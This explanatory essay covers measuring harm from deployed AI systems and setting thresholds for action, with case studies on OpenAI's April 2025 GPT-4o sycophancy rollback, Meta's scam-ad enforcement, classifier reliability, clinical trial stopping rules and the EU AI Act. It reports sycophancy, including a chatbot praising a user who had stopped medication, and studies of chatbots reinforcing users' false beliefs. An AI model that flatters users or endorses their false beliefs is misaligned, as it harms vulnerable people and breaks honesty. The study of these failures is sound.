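If an audit includes only cleared X-rays, the radiologists know that the tool judged every one normal. Hospitals could avoid this by mixing the cleared X-rays, unmarked, into radiologists' ordinary lists. This would also address a concern Nash and colleagues mention, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

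### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback shows what can happen when a company has plenty of data but none about the relevant harm. The company trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that rate highly. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

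OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say.

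Before release, OpenAI's model did well in offline tests, which use prepared conversations and no live users. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it had not told the testers to look for it, and none of its release tests measured it. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

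The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

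Users had meanwhile posted alarming examples, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI corrected the update, but its account doesn't estimate how many people the update hurt, so the evidence of harm is anecdotal and there is no harm rate.

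Five days from first release to restored version is fast, but luck helped. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that sycophancy was unusually likely to go viral because it seemed to affect everyone and anybody could produce a funny or shocking screenshot in a minute. They suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a reporting system by showing OpenAI that many people had the same complaint. A fault that affected only a few thousand people and produced dull screenshots might have lasted much longer.

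### What a measure of that harm would have had to capture

The simplest useful measure would have been the share of conversations in which the model endorsed a false belief or a dangerous plan, compared with the share for the version it was replacing. OpenAI could have calculated this before release by giving both versions the same prompts, such as a thousand messages from imaginary users who say they have stopped taking their medication. This was feasible in April 2025. Georgetown Law lists public test sets for sycophancy, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

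Such a test measures the model's behaviour but not the harm that may result. To get closer to measuring harm, the company would also have needed to know how often people in a fragile state received these answers and whether they acted on them. To find that out, it would have had to follow some users, with their consent, beyond a single conversation.

User ratings cannot replace other data on harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's Claude chatbot had rated. The researchers used AI to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a theory about being watched. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were above average even where the user seemed to have adopted a false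 belief. They were well below average where the user had already acted on Claude's advice or moral verdicts against their own values, and regret was often the reason. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that users recognize, but someone who has just become convinced of a conspiracy is likely to approve of the conversation.

Training on human preferences may not always make this worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people would favour and that companies use in training. On 360 prompts written to tempt Claude into harmful answers, choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful answers by much. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why the result differed from that for raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down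 data.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models, and published estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It has since worked on "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. These are the right things to measure. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

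The rollback also restored a version that may have had a problem that developed more slowly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers built a monitoring method that processes posts in the order they appeared, and found that it could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the rollback.

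This is good evidence that public posts can give early warning of harm, but not that they can measure it. A post about emotional attachment may not describe harm, because the attachment may do the person good. People also post about what seems new or upsetting, so the number of posts can rise or fall without a matching change in the number of users. For example, posts about programming with ChatGPT became rarer, which the researchers think may be because it had become routine. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more educated than the general population. Someone deep in a private relationship with a chatbot may never post about it. The researchers also ran the test on past data, already knowing what had happened.

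### Letting affected people trigger an evaluation

Dai and colleagues propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting* that reporting should not depend on what happens to go viral. Their scheme has three parts:

1. Anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns.
3. The administrator decides in advance which patterns will lead to action, such as an investigation or a rollback.

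Two American systems illustrate why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to reply. Individuals get answers, and academics have found worrying trends in the complaints. But Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the complaints as a whole led to new enforcement or legislation. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) treats a single report as weak evidence and looks for side effects that people report unusually often after a given vaccine, which has uncovered several real side effects.

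Who runs a reporting scheme affects what it can do. A company like OpenAI could match reports to its updates and roll one back the same day, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A charity or regulator has no such conflict of interest, but it can't change the system and may run out of money. In a Mozilla project, volunteers used a browser extension to flag YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The project found that speakers of languages other than English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. A hospital that buys an AI tool is in between, since it can restrict the tool's use and press the manufacturer to fix it.

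Under-reporting remains a problem, but there is a partial way around it when the harm falls mainly on one group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed to the system. If the first is at least β times the second, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. The number b, which allows for differences in reporting, is the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. In the paper's example, a group appears among the reports 1.75 times as often as its size would predict, and nobody believes that any group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. The group's risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The overall reporting rate cancels out,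 so the administrator doesn't need to know whether one harmed person in five reports or one in fifty.

The invented benefits office could use this. Suppose one in twenty wrongly suspended claimants complains. Over ten weeks, the office would get about 100 justified complaints with the original tool, 10 of them from disabled people, and 75 with the updated tool, 45 of them from disabled people. An office that counted only total complaints would see an improvement. But disabled people are 10.3% of honest claimants and now account for 60% of the complaints, 5.8 times their share. Even if they were twice as likely as the average claimant to complain about a wrongful suspension, their risk of one would have to be at least 2.9 times the average.

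The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They fed the VAERS reports in date order into three versions of a statistical test that compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Published studies identified young men as the most affected group only later. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and a real administrator might not.

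Comparing each group's share of the reports would miss an update that doubled the harm to every group equally, because the shares would stay the same. The comparison also requires the administrator to know who belongs to which group, and DWP often did not know whether someone was disabled. A reporting scheme open to everyone is also vulnerable to organized campaigns, like those that flood a product with bad reviews. Dai and Raji's team accept that only real trials can show how serious these problems are, and they know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

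### How reliable are AI classifiers at labelling harm?

A company with millions of conversations a day can't have people read them all, so it uses another AI model to label them. Studies from 2026 suggest that these classifiers are good at finding cases for people to review but much worse at counting them.

Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to label 391,562 messages with 28 codes, such as whether a user expressed suicidal thoughts. They then labelled 560 of the messages themselves, and the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.57 between the model and the humans and 0.61 among the humans. The model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, although people did not agree especially well.

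Two of the researchers checked the most serious codes by reading every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%), even though the team had set a strict cut-off to limit false flags. The logs came from people in serious trouble. Among ordinary users, real cases would be rarer, so a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong. The check also couldn't find suicidal messages the model had missed, such as those that used euphemisms. Moore and colleagues recommend caution with any claim about proportions that rests on AI labels.

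An AI judge can detect most harmful responses and still wrongly flag many harmless ones. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of conversations between clients and AI counsellors, an AI judge found 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that human annotators considered harmful, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. In a hypothetical set of 100 dialogues, suppose humans judge 80 harmful, and the AI flags 74 of those and 12 of the other 20. It has found 92.5% of the harmful dialogues and agrees with the humans on 82 of 100, but kappa is only 0.37 because it also flagged 60% of the harmless ones. On real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, almost all of its flags would be false alarms.

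Classifiers also seem to do best when the danger is obvious. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of how chatbots handled suicidal users with clinicians' ratings. The judge and clinicians agreed more closely when the user was in immediate danger or spoke openly about it than when the signs were subtler, although the researchers urge caution about this breakdown. The judge was also more lenient than the clinicians in rating whether the chatbot had guided the user towards human help.

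Sharma and colleagues had Claude grade conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and report that over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". An earlier screening step, meant to remove irrelevant conversations, also removed slightly more than a tenth of those with a moderate or severe problem. The researchers say that their method gives a broad picture and should not be used for precise estimates. They found that users acted on or adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, partly because people who are harmed after a conversation often don't come back to report it.

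An operator can get a much better estimate by having people check a sample of the conversations the classifier flagged and a sample of those it didn't. Suppose it flags 2,000 out of a million conversations. Reviewers read 200 of those and confirm 124, which suggests about 1,240 real cases. They also read 5,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find one more case. That suggests about 200 cases among all the unflagged conversations, but because of chance in sampling, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,100. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged conversations, and reading more of the flagged ones wouldn't reduce it.

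## How a harm threshold is set

An operator that estimates, say, 1,440 harmful conversations in a million still has to decide whether that is too many. The answer depends on what people are entitled to and what they get in return, so more data will not settle it. Someone has to choose a threshold and give a reason for it.

### Five grounds for a number

The easiest limit to defend is that a system should do no more harm than what came before it. The data usually exist, and the people affected are no worse off as a group. But the past may be a poor standard. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the news agency's 2025 articles on internal documents from Meta. According to the documents, Meta cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of its Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. In February 2025 its managers dropped the aim of raising Chinese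 ads to the standard of other countries' ads, and planned only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had wanted to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

Harm can also build up if the baseline moves with each update. If each update is allowed to be 5% more harmful than the version it replaces, ten updates can raise harm by 63%. An operator can prevent this by fixing the baseline at one date. If harm was already too high on that date, the operator can lower the limit every year.

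Many would ask a machine that takes over people's work to do no worse than a competent person. One objection is that machines fail differently. A tired doctor misreads a few scans in an afternoon, but a faulty update can make a machine misread the same kind of scan in every hospital that uses it. A doctor and a machine with the same average error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm in their worst week. I would keep the comparison but also limit the harm allowed in any one week.

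An economist would more likely ask whether the system's benefits outweigh its harm. The usual objection is that totals don't show who is harmed. The benefits tool's update saved most honest claimants trouble but harmed disabled claimants, and its total benefit could easily exceed its total harm. The usual reply is to add a cap on harm to each subgroup. That is sensible, but the cap has to be justified separately, because comparing totals doesn't show how much harm to one subgroup is acceptable.

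A right that no benefit outweighs may justify a harm threshold. If a tool stopped people's payments because they were disabled, most of us would object before asking how much fraud it had caught. Critics answer that every benefits office makes errors, with or without software, so a right never to have payments wrongly suspended would force the office to close. The right can instead be defined as something the office can always provide, such as having a person read the file before any payment stops, which makes a limit of zero violations realistic.

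The remaining basis for a threshold is what the people exposed to the harm would accept. This is appealing because they are the ones who get hurt, but they may not understand the risk or agree with one another, and someone desperate for money may accept almost anything. The office could instead ask what limit people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be an honest claimant, a disabled claimant or a taxpayer. Even this doesn't produce a number, because thinkers disagree about what people would choose. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would want the best average outcome, while the philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. Asking a panel of claimants is still worthwhile, because an operator may otherwise never learn how a five-week wait for money affects someone.

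The table applies each ground to the benefits tool. The new figures are invented: experienced staff wrongly suspend 3% of honest disabled claimants, catching a fraud saves £2,000, a wrongful suspension costs £1,500, and a panel of claimants would accept a wrongful suspension rate of 1%.

| Ground | Limit | Original tool | Updated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than before | 2.0% of honest disabled claimants | Sets the baseline | Fails, at 9.0% |
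| No worse than competent staff | 3.0% of honest disabled claimants | Passes, at 2.0% | Fails, at 9.0% |
| Balance of costs | Harm must cost less than the fraud caught | Passes, £300,000 against £480,000 | Passes, £225,000 against £420,000 |
| A right | No suspension before a person reads the file | Fails | Fails |
| Acceptance by claimants | 1.0% of honest disabled claimants | Fails, at 2.0% | Fails, at 9.0% |

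On the balance of costs, the update is acceptable and also preferable, with a weekly surplus of £195,000 against £180,000 without it. It fails on every other ground. An office that announces "our limit is 3%" therefore tells people very little unless it also explains why it chose that limit.

### The cost rule for a single case

Costs can also determine a decision threshold. Suppose a platform's software estimates a probability p that an advertiser is a fraudster. Let C_F be the cost of acting wrongly (banning an honest advertiser) and C_H the cost of failing to act (leaving a fraudster in business).

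If the platform bans the advertiser, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_H. Banning is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_H

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_H), and so

p > C_F / (C_F + C_H)

If banning an honest user does as much harm (C_F) as failing to ban a fraudster (C_H), the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not a fraudster. More generally, a platform that bans users whose probability of fraud exceeds t behaves as if C_F / C_H were t / (1 − t).

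| Bar for acting | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with failing to act |
|---|---|
| 10% | One ninth |
| 50% | Equal |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

The first row is the rule that doctors often use with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and it implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation. A 95% bar for banning advertisers instead makes the false alarm the worse error, with one wrongful ban 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. Suppose 100 advertisers each have a 95% chance of being fraudsters, so about 95 are and 5 are not. At this bar the platform is indifferent between banning all of them and banning none, so it must regard 5 wrongful bans as exactly as bad as 95 missed fraudsters.

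Reading the threshold this way requires calibrated probabilities. If 99% of the advertisers that the software scores at 95% are fraudsters, the platform is demanding more certainty than it thinks, and the true ratio is 99 to 1. The rule also assumes that the platform has only two options.

### Meta's thresholds for scam advertising

Meta bans advertisers only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain that they are scammers, according to the documents that Reuters obtained. If the systems are less certain but the company still believes that an advertiser is a likely scammer, it applies "penalty bids", which make the advertiser pay more to win ad auctions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta shows scam ads with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day and earns about $7 billion a year from them, according to the documents. Stone called the documents a selective view that distorts Meta's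 approach.

Reuters does not report that anyone at Meta ever weighed a wrongful ban at 19 missed scams. The penalty bids also make the bar easier to defend, because they give the company a third option. Suppose that a higher price prevents half of the harm a fraudster would do, and costs an honest advertiser a tenth of what a ban would. Suppose also that C_F and C_H are equal, and set both to 1. The expected costs are then:

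- doing nothing: p
- charging more: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p
- banning: 1 − p

Charging more has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 17% and 64%, so having that option raises the threshold for a ban from 50% to 64%. Under the same assumptions about what a penalty does, a 95% threshold would mean treating a wrongful ban as about 10.6 times as bad as a missed fraudster, instead of 19 times. The lower ratio counts in Meta's favour, but it is still remarkably high.

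How much harm a penalty prevents therefore matters. Stone said that in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Reuters pointed out that Meta also earns more from each scam ad that still runs. One advertiser that paid the penalty, Beijing Tengze Technology, was among Meta's 200 largest worldwide. Meta had found that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties with the firm.

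Meta's thresholds for repeat offenders are harder to justify. Its staff had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before the company blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. A large advertiser loses more from a wrongful ban, but it also does more damage if it is a fraudster. If both losses are 50 times as large, their ratio is the same, so the threshold should be too. A strike count is unfair to an honest company that runs a huge number of ads, since a few will break some rule by accident, but a violation rate would solve that problem. Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Meta, suggests something similar for the agencies that bring in advertisers. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that he would measure each agency's violation rate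 every quarter or year and drop those above a threshold.

Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, according to a document, the team vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. A guardrail metric normally stops a company from improving revenue at the expense of safety, but this one protected revenue by limiting enforcement.

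Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from ads it considered a higher legal risk, so the $135 million limit was about 4% of that revenue. The team could not have used the whole limit to remove scams, because revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads also counted towards it.

Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of Reuters' reporting fits this, as it says Meta's executives also planned to earn a smaller share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Meta estimated that share at 10.1% for 2024, and its targets were 7.3% for the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. The first reduction, 2.8 percentage points, is far more than 0.15% of revenue, so the 0.15% probably did not cap everything the company did. Stone also called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads,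 but gave no corrected figure.

The planned reductions are a kind of harm threshold, though a share of revenue is a weak measure of harm. A scammer who pays $1,000 for ads raises Meta's figure by the same amount whether the scam takes $200,000 from one pensioner or nothing.

### Who bears the costs, and who chooses

The threshold set by the cost rule depends on whose costs are counted. In an invented example, an advertiser spends $5,000 a month on a platform. If the advertiser is honest, a ban costs it $10,000 in profit and the platform $5,000 in revenue. If it is a fraudster, leaving it alone costs users $50,000. If the rule counts everyone's losses but no gains from fraud, C_F is $15,000 and C_H is $50,000, so the platform should ban the advertiser if the probability of fraud is above 15 / 65, or 23%.

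If the platform counts only its own money, banning the advertiser costs it $5,000 whether or not there is any fraud. Suppose that leaving a fraudster alone costs it $1,000 in expected fines and lost trust. Every ban then loses the platform money, so no probability of fraud is high enough to justify one.

Some of Meta's staff compared costs in this way. A document from November 2024 stated that the $3.5 billion from legally risky scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over them. In another document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. The November document also said that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. Meta's *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026), a statement about fraud protection in Poland, argues that scams undermine trust in the advertising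 on which the company's business depends. That is true, so a missed scam costs Meta more than the fine. But users bear most of the loss, and they had no part in choosing 95% or 0.15%.

The people who chose the threshold had revenue to protect. In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. They proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million of that, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of advertising growth would not object. Meta says that these figures were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

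Larger penalties would change a company's calculation. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly by failing to properly assess how severe scam ads were. If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of annual revenue (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). Meta's 2025 revenue was over $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, which exceeds what the legally risky ads earned in a year. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). Meta rejects the Commission's finding and calls the lawsuit unfounded.

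In its defence, Meta says that it removed 159 million scam ads in a year and that it wants 90% of its revenue to come from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in 2025. The revenue share is more informative than the number of removals, which has no denominator and can rise because there are more scams to remove.

An outsider who sets a threshold also has to choose a measure that the company can't manipulate. Japanese regulators used to search Meta's public library of ads for scams. Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), another Reuters article, says that Meta's staff worked out which keywords people were using, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. The deletions removed real scams, but they also made Facebook and Instagram look cleaner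 than they were. That would have been much harder if the regulators had used a random sample of the ads that people saw.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have dealt with the same conflict of interest for decades. In a large trial, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in, while the company sponsoring the trial and the doctors treating the patients usually do not see them. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, and the sponsor, which formally makes the decision, seldom refuses. The researchers write down the stopping rules before the first results arrive, so nobody can adjust the rules to suit the data.

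Rules for stopping a clinical trial early usually require less evidence of harm than of benefit. Suppose that 1,000 patients get a new drug and 1,000 get a placebo, and 100 of the placebo patients have died by the halfway point. A common rule for benefit requires a difference that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials of a drug with no effect. The trial would then stop for benefit if the drug group had 60 deaths or fewer, at least 40 below the placebo group. If the rule for harm requires only a difference that chance would produce less than once in 20 such trials, the trial would stop for harm if the drug group had 128 deaths or more, at least 28 above the placebo group.

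Trials have good reasons to treat stopping for harm differently from stopping for benefit. Patients agreed to try a drug that might help them, and hardly anyone would agree to keep taking one that is probably killing people. Evidence of benefit has to convince doctors outside the trial, and early results tend to exaggerate how well a drug works. Stopping early for benefit also means researchers learn little about side effects that develop slowly.

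A rule that stops a trial on weaker evidence of harm will sometimes end the trial of a good drug because of a chance result, and future patients will lose that drug. Committees reduce this risk by treating the rule as a guide and checking whether other outcomes also suggest harm. Repeated looks at the data also require statistical adjustments.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit in its trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women. Its rules allowed a 5% risk of wrongly stopping for harm, but only a 2.5% risk of wrongly stopping for benefit. In 2002, after an average follow-up of about five years, the number of breast cancers crossed the limit for harm, and the committee monitoring the trial recommended stopping it.

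The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, an earlier American study, shows why the rule has to be based on harm rather than performance. It tested drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, which doctors expected would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 the researchers stopped two of them, encainide and flecainide, because 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

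Few AI operators have anything like such a committee. The same company typically builds the system, collects the data, sets the limit and decides whether the system has crossed it. An independent committee would be the easiest part of the medical model to copy, since it needs no new statistics.

The lower standard of evidence for harm used in clinical trials transfers less well to deployed AI systems. Patients in a trial can usually go back to ordinary care, but people may depend on a deployed system for their safety. In the invented hospital ward where warnings prevented 30 dangerous drops in blood pressure, switching the model off on weak evidence would hurt patients. The case for stopping early is strongest when there is a good alternative, such as the previous version of a chatbot.

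### Warning levels, stop levels and grave cases

With a single threshold, the operator must choose between reacting too often and reacting too late. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore separates warning thresholds from stop thresholds, and recommends that each laboratory define its own criteria instead of using a universal cut-off.

The cost rule explains why the two levels should differ. Suppose that a needless investigation costs the benefits office £5,000 of staff time, and that failing to investigate a real fault costs £95,000. The office should investigate once the probability of a fault exceeds 5%. Switching the tool off is more expensive, because fraud then goes undetected. If doing so needlessly costs £150,000, and failing to do so when there is a serious fault costs £100,000, the office should wait until the probability exceeds 60%. Its rules might look like this:

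| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Over 3% of honest claimants in any subgroup wrongly lose payments | Staff look for the cause within a week |
| Stop | Over 5% in any subgroup | The tool stops suspending payments, and staff decide each case |
| Grave case | One claimant loses their home or dies after a wrongful suspension | A senior manager investigates the same day |

With a rate of 9% for disabled claimants, the updated tool would go straight to the stop level. The last row does not depend on a rate, because one death among 9,700 honest claimants is 0.01%, which no percentage limit would catch.

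In *The Watchtower Imperative*, a proposal for outside evaluation of AI, Williams and Scurrell (2026) also want the severity of incidents, rather than their number, to decide what gets escalated. They would judge severity by both the error and the user, including how well the user understands what an AI system is and how much they can put at stake by acting on its answer. Bad investment advice is more serious for a confused 80-year-old who controls their savings than for a ten-year-old. A single case like the 80-year-old's would trigger escalation, even if many milder ones would not. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that researchers have yet to validate these factors.

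Used alone, this approach would miss harm that builds up slowly. Ten thousand users who each become a little more dependent on a chatbot may never produce a single grave case. Williams and Scurrell recognize this problem and, elsewhere in the paper, ask regulators to add up low-severity signals. An operator can combine the two proposals by triggering correction after one grave case, or when the rate of milder cases reaches a set level.

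Whoever assigns severity has a great deal of power. In 2022, Meta classified scam ads as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience, according to a document Reuters saw. In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud that had used ads on Facebook and Instagram. An operator should therefore write down what makes a case severe before it has any cases to classify, preferably in terms of what happened to the victim.

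### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on grave cases rather than rates. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report every serious incident, a category that includes deaths and serious damage to health, to the authorities of the country where it happened. One incident is enough. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and European Commission's *Article 73* gives these outer limits:

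| Incident | Days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

A provider has more time to report a death than a failed power grid, possibly because it often takes longer to find out whether software contributed to a death. However, the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link, and may send an incomplete report first.

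After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 72* deals with the slower kind of harm. It requires providers to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, to show whether the system still complies with the Act. It doesn't set a harm rate at which the provider must act.

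Non-compliance also triggers the duty in Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system. Under a separate duty in the European Commission's text, a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The text again gives no number for how large the risk must be.

Most of this does not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 concern the same high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including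 a template. If it publishes on the last day, the first providers will have three months to apply the guidance.

The lack of numbers is partly reasonable. No single rate could suit both a recruitment tool and a heart monitor, and an official limit might encourage companies to stop improving once they had met it. One of the few figures is the Commission's draft minimum for damage to property, 5% of the purchase price. But leaving the number to providers creates the same problem as at Meta, because the company that chooses the limit also pays to enforce it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring providers to publish their own limits, and their reasons for choosing them, before deployment.

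The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited manufacturers, hospitals and the public to describe how they monitor medical AI in use, with a deadline of 1 December 2025. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks what prompts them to evaluate a device more intensively, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It proposes no thresholds of its own, and the agency stressed that the document was for discussion only and was not draft guidance. Most of its questions are about the device's performance, and none covers how many injured patients should be enough to withdraw it.

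## How to tell that a threshold has been crossed

Suppose the benefits office adopts the limit "no worse than before", meaning that no more than 2% of honest disabled claimants should wrongly lose their payments. With 1,000 such claimants a week, a 2% rate produces an average of 20 wrongful suspensions. Even if that rate never changes, the weekly count will exceed 20 by chance in 44% of weeks, and an office that raised an alarm each time would investigate nearly every other week and find nothing.

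Raising the line to 30 helps only partly. The count still passes 30 by chance in 1.3% of weeks, which gives a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If a fault raised the true rate to 2.8%, the count would still be 30 or below in about seven weeks out of ten.

### Why repeated checking misleads

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. That is tolerable for a single test, but an office that runs 52 independent weekly tests has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year.

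If the office instead re-tests all the data it has collected so far, the tests overlap and the chance of a false alarm over a year is lower, about one in three, but it keeps growing as the testing continues. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test will raise a false alarm if people apply it for long enough, even to a perfectly stable model.

The mistake seems to be common. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual way of monitoring an AI judge (a model that scores another system's answers), which is to compare the judge with human ratings over a recent window and run a test at the 5% significance level each time a new rating arrives. On data streams in which nothing changed, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time. In another experiment, where the judge did change, 16 of the method's 60 detections came before the change.

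The obvious fix is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. The office would then have to wait for a week with at least 36 wrongful suspensions, and at a true rate of 2.8%, only about one week in twelve would have that many. The office would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

### The CUSUM chart

Testing each week separately throws away useful information, because five slightly bad weeks in a row are much more suspicious than one. The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence:

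1. Choose a reference value k, roughly halfway between the normal count and the count the office most wants to catch. Here the normal count is 20, and the office wants to catch a rise to 30, so k is 25.
2. Each week, add the new count to the running total and subtract k.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h, here 10.

The running total is S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), where x_t is this week's count. In the invented figures below, a fault raises the true rate to 2.8% starting in week 5.

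| Week | Wrongful suspensions | Count minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −8 | 0 |
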